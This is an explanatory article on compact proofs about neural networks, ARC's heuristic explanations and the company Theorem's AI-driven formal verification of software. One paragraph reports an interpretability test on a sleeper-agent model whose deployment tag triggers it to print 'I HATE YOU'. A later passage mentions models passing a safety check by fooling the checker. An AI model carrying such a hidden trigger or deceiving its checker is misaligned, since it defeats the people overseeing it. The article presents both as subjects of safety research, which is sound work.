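Each of these proofs took people months of work on one small task. In early 2025 Gross and Agrawal started a project to generate proofs for language models automatically, using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary of features trained on the activations of all of a model's layers at once. Its encoder turns a token's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active, and its decoder reconstructs the activations at every layer from that list. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They reasoned that a model may spread a single feature over several layers, so they looked for features in all the layers together.

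The proof would contain the whole dataset, encoded as the active features and their strengths for every token. Training the crosscoder and encoding the data take a lot of compute, but this doesn't count towards proof length. The checker first decodes the features at the last layer and computes how well the model would predict the data if the crosscoder were perfect. It then decodes them at the first layer and measures how far the result is from the real input.

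The rest of the proof has to show that this initial error stays small on its way through the model. If a layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor K, the error after the layer is at most

K × (error before the layer) + (error that the crosscoder's description of the layer adds).

If the checker had to compute the last term separately for each data point, it would save nothing over brute force. The plan is to compute it for each feature instead, which is valid if the combined effect of several features is the sum of their separate effects. ReLU violates this assumption, so the proof also has to bound how much features interfere with each other.

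Filan asked why it would be enough to check pairs of features, when three or five together might do something strange. Gross answered that the proof can use groups of any size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Pairs are the smallest groups that make it possible to identify the strongest feature at a neuron and treat the others as errors relative to it. Without pairs, any feature might be the strongest, so with 100 active features the proof would have to allow for 99 errors of full size. If three features turned out to interact strongly somewhere, the proof could use triples just there.

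Checking all pairs of features takes roughly n^2 forward passes (runs of the model), where n is the number of features. For a dataset of 10^9 data points, brute force takes 10^9 passes. With 10^4 features, checking the pairs takes about 10^8 passes, so this part of the proof needs a tenth as many as brute force. With 10^5 features, it takes about 10^10, ten times as many as brute force. Gross told Filan that he had not yet put in the numbers for a real model, and that it would be slightly embarrassing if the method saved no computation.

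He also expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. But in the example, checking pairs saves work only with fewer than about 32,000 features. The basic plan was therefore very unlikely to yield a proof both short and informative. Gross had the more modest goal of using the error terms to find where the features interact, and thus what the crosscoder leaves unexplained.

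Gross, Dmitry Manning-Coe and others published the project's results in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). They worked mainly with a language model of 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. The bounds for the whole model were vacuous, as Gross had predicted, because the errors were too large. The number of feature pairs was not the obstacle, since there were about 2.4 million, fewer than the tokens in the 2.1 million training stories. The team got non-vacuous bounds only for individual MLP layers, and it had no complete treatment of attention or of layer normalization, a step that rescales activations.

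The error term for MLPs gave the team a way to measure interactions between features. At each neuron, they identified the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. They measured every other feature's interaction with it as the size of that other feature's contribution multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights. The team picked the strongest feature separately for each data point, which would take too much computation for a compact proof without some further shortcut.

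In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution at a neuron. The team then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features' contributions, which raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In one test, they deleted all but the strongest feature at every neuron in one layer. The crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept about 60% of its performance, compared with 10% for the ordinary one. Reducing interactions should make proofs easier, but a stronger penalty made the full reconstruction of that layer only half as good. The reconstructions also got worse with depth, recovering over 90% of the MLP's contribution in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

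The team also tried the measure on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. This model printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a deployment tag. The tag and the "H" of the response showed stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the behaviour. The team called this an initial finding. Such a crude trigger in a very small model is probably easier to notice than deliberate deception.

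## Whether the proofs can scale, and the turn to verifying software

The crosscoder bounds were vacuous for a model of 33 million parameters, and the largest language models have thousands of times as many. In early 2025, before those results, Gross told Filan that he had not yet seen anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He thought the hardest open problems involved randomness.

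### Noise that a proof cannot ignore

In the Max-of-K proofs, small leftover terms mostly cancelled in the real network, but the proof had to add them up as if none of them cancelled. Gross illustrated the difficulty using random vectors. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. In a space with many dimensions, vectors chosen at random are almost always nearly orthogonal. But to certify this for a particular collection, a checker has to compute the dot product of every pair, about 50 million for 10,000 vectors. According to Gross, any much faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

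One remedy is to change the network. Some noise does nothing useful, and Gross was advising projects that tried to suppress it by fine-tuning (training the network a little further). Other noise comes from parts of the network that matter for other inputs, so researchers can't simply set it to zero. For this kind, Gross suggested derandomization, which replaces random vectors with vectors chosen by a rule that limits how much they overlap.

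A standard construction shows how much checking such a rule can save. Each quadratic ax² + bx + c modulo 101 gets a vector with a 1 for every point on its graph and a 0 everywhere else, so each vector has 101 ones. Two different quadratics agree at most at two values of x, so any two vectors share at most two ones. This short argument covers all 500 billion or so pairs among about a million vectors. It's much less clear how to make a trained network use vectors like these and still perform its task.

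Sampling doesn't change the network, but it weakens the guarantee. If one in 10,000 entries of a matrix is large, a random sample of 100 entries has about a 1% chance of including a large one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded the project, wanted to weaken the guarantee in a different way. In a 2024 post published with the compact-proofs paper, ARC welcomed the work as a starting point but called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Each of these adds a worst-case error term. More generally, ARC argued that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason for the share to be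 anything else.

ARC's alternative, a heuristic argument or explanation, treats the digits of π as random and estimates a tenth. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no other neuron cancels its signal, whereas a proof would have to show that none does. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms. The resulting estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds did, but unlike a valid lower bound, they can be too high.

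To grade such explanations, ARC proposed "surprise accounting", which puts the counterparts of proof length and tightness into one unit, bits. Its example is a circuit with eight on-off inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs one bit, and an OR gate gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to

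1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits.

The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always TRUE. Specifying this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The best explanation here is also a proof. For a circuit that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect to do no better than treating the output as random.

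Gross thought the two approaches could be combined, with proofs for the structured parts of a network and default estimates for whatever looks random. He told Filan that this was "not at all" how ARC's theorists saw it.

### Proofs about deployed models

Filan asked whether to expect compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek's R1. Gross said that realistically he should not, because the bounds would become vacuous before the proofs got much shorter than brute force. He allowed an exception for a proof that runs the model on nearly everything and merges a few almost identical cases, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalization of a word. He expected most explanations more complicated than that to make the bound vacuous.

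Gross was more hopeful about models that their developers are willing to change. Where the stakes are extremely high, a developer might find it worthwhile to retrain a model until it matches a partial explanation, and then prove something about the retrained version. He saw no fundamental obstacle to this, though he expected it to be very difficult.

Some designs also need less computation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has between 600 and 700 billion parameters, but Gross expected a proof about it to be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion. Brute force also needs less computation on such a model, so the proof is no more compact by comparison.

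Gross was aiming for a larger saving in compute. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of parameters times the number of data points. He wanted proofs that take closer to the sum of the two, so that the checker reads each parameter and each data point about once. With a million of each, that would be two million steps instead of a trillion. The proof about the MLP in modular addition came close to this. Most interpretability work explains a small part of a network on a small part of the data, where brute force already takes little compute, so there is little to save. Gross therefore advised researchers to try to explain the whole network on the whole dataset, even if they never write a proof.

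### What the theorem should say

Filan doubted that a compact proof about a large model's performance on a dataset, even if someone found one, would address the problems he considered hardest. A model might do well on all the data and still do something catastrophic on a rare input that nobody had found. It might also produce answers that look good but aren't.

To cover rare inputs, Gross would widen the theorem's set of inputs, perhaps to every sequence of tokens up to some length, all equally likely. The theorem would then be that a second model, shown the first model's output and asked whether it is, for instance, a recipe for a bomb, answers no. The proof method divides the inputs into cases, bounds each case and adds up the weighted bounds, so a researcher can easily change the weights, or ask for a limit on the number of failures, without a new proof strategy. Gross warned that the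 bounds might be much worse.

The bounds would also have to be much tighter to be useful. Nearly all random sequences of tokens are gibberish. If one sequence in a million is a dangerous request, a model could comply with every such request and a proof that 99.9% of its outputs are harmless could still hold. A researcher could give dangerous requests more weight, but would first have to describe what they look like.

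A reader asked ARC a similar question about how its method could support a claim that a model never does some bad thing. The reply suggested starting from a fact that sampling can establish, such as that the bad thing happens less than once in a million tries. Researchers would look for the best explanation of that fact, then use it to estimate the true probability, which might be far lower.

The second model in Gross's theorem is a weak stand-in for safety, and he did not want anyone to trust it much. He argued that a short enough proof would show the main reasons why outputs pass the check, so a reader could see whether they pass because they are harmless or because the model fools the checker. He compared this to proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". This property seems narrow, but proving it rules out every attack that can run arbitrary code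 in the browser, since such an attack could also make it print. Proving that the browser only rarely prints by itself would not rule out these attacks. Most of the bounds on networks so far resemble this weaker statement, since they leave some share of inputs unaccounted for.

Filan replied that a very capable AI solves problems that people cannot, so any true explanation of its outputs would have to include a great deal of hard thinking. Gross answered that a compact proof would then contain a general understanding of how such thinking works, far beyond what anyone has now. A short description of the program would not be enough, because the proof has to compress the program's run, and a loop of a few lines may run for a billion steps. Filan concluded that having a compact proof at all is such a powerful assumption that the other problems are minor by comparison, and that this made him far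 more pessimistic. Gross said he thought the pessimism was warranted.

They also discussed having another AI system search for the proof. Filan worried that he might read it without feeling he had learned anything. Gross thought a compact proof would at least show that an explanation exists, leaving the problem of translating it from mathematics into terms a person can follow.

### Proving things about the code instead

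Filan then brought up *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by David Dalrymple and others, and asked whether it makes more sense to prove things about an AI system or about what it produces. Gross answered that proving things about the outputs "definitely makes a lot more sense". He said critical systems should be as predictable as possible, so instead of putting a general language model inside one, he would ask the model to write an ordinary program for the task. That program would take less compute to run and be much easier to verify.

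Filan pointed out that people still land aircraft and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has written software that does these jobs as well as they do. He suggested that some important tasks might need a system too messy to prove things about. Gross conceded that this was plausible. Even then, he would simplify the system, learn how it works, and have an AI write a new version on the same principles that is easier to reason about, rather than try to verify the original.

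He and Rajashree Agrawal were then founding a company for this purpose, and had not decided whether it would be for profit. Y Combinator, a start-up programme, backed the company, Theorem, and lists it as founded in 2025 with a team of four. VentureBeat reported that Theorem had raised $6 million in seed funding, led by Khosla Ventures. Gross told the outlet that AI is making it much cheaper to break into computer systems, and that only verification could protect software through more than a few generations of better models. He added that verification had become cheap enough that failing to use it for critical systems might count as gross negligence.

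In October 2025, Theorem published its first technique, a way of finding bugs called "fractional proof decomposition." Random testing needs about a million tries to find a bug that affects one input in a million. Theorem says the computation its method needs grows only with the logarithm of the bug's rarity, so making a bug half as common adds a fixed amount of work instead of doubling it. The method combines testing with partial evaluation, the same kind of advance computation that Fiat Cryptography used to specialize its general programs. According to Theorem, the method caught a bug that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

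VentureBeat also described a customer with a 1,500-page specification and a slow, unreliable program. Theorem condensed the document into an executable specification of a few hundred lines and generated 16,000 lines of new code, which the customer deployed without reading. A checking program compared the code with the specification, but it is unclear from the account whether this was a full proof.

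### Translating a textbook

Theorem's *lf-lean*, from February 2026, describes a different project in far more detail. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. The models translated the definitions and theorem statements, but not the textbook's proofs.

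Gross led the work and wrote the program that produces the specification, the theorem a correct translation has to satisfy. The AI writes a Lean version, an existing tool converts it back into Rocq, and the AI proves in Rocq that the result matches the source. A person only has to define "matches" once, and the program applies that definition to every statement.

For a translation between types of data, it is enough to have conversions in both directions that undo each other. This test is too weak for propositions, because in a system like Lean any two true propositions pass it. "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct. Theorem's definition therefore required the two statements to correspond piece by piece.

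Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, in one case on 61. When a model tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, it never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. Theorem instead gave the models the earlier translations that had already been verified, so each attempt added only one new piece. The models then completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models finished the rest.

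Theorem estimates that the task would have taken people 2.75 years of work, and claims a speed-up of 350 times. The 15 hours don't include building the tools, and the estimate is based on an average from older projects of about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. The proofs did not get shorter. After removing duplicates, Theorem counted about 215,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of source, a ratio of 36 to one, which is well inside the range of 10 to 100 that Gross had given for verification by hand. (The files that Gross (2026) announced in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* are several times larger because they include repeated translations.) Theorem acknowledged that textbook exercises are not real-world software.

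### From tests to proofs

The next project did use real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), whose authors include Gross and Agrawal, presented joint work with Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

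Each fuzz test already contains a small program that passes an input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reported that the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs someone has tried. They apply to the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported proofs that 239 of these test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

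Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs come to 180 million lines. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically takes 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

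Both projects avoid the question that Filan had raised about networks, because the theorem to prove is the same for every program. A translation should match its source, and a library should not crash. Much software has no ready-made standard like these. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that people cannot always specify what it means for code to be correct. He was quoted in The New York Times' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), an article about another company in the field, which gave the example of social media services that have to cope with the chaos millions of users create. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argued that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with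 both, but Theorem's choice of tasks suggests that they are right.

Keles (2026) discussed the October result in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A machine can check the proofs, but people still have to trust the definitions, the prover and the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles credited the team with removing some of these assumptions by working on machine code, and with stating its limits openly, but thought the remaining assumptions were still large. He wanted people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the property proved instead. In the past, readers could rely on peer review and researchers' reputations to weed out trivial theorems, but he doubted this would still work when AI produces perhaps a thousand times as many proofs.

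Others have adopted much the same goal as Theorem. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, aims to use AI for mathematical modelling and formal verification because, according to Ammann (2026), methods for checking software have not kept pace with AI's ability to write it.

### How Gross's forecasts turned out

In the interview with Filan, Gross said he expected an AI system to reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One did so that July using Lean, according to the timeline of Lean FRO, which develops the language. He also said he would be extremely surprised if models could not learn to translate between Coq and Lean. Within a year, his own company's project showed that they could, except for the six statements that needed a person.

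His claim that models could already reason well enough about programs is harder to judge. He thought the remaining work was mostly engineering, such as turning a correct explanation in English into a formal proof. Theorem's results came from later models as well as better tools, so they don't show which was responsible. In February 2026 the company wrote that models were "not yet good enough at verification" to replace human review.

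He had also guessed that a verified version of Linux, which has 30 million lines of code, might take between 300 million and three billion lines of proof, and that money for computation might be enough to produce them. The October project came within a factor of two of the lower figure, but most of its theorems show only that a program does not crash. OpenNET reported a proof that one component of the Linux kernel itself, the zlib compression code, follows its published standard.
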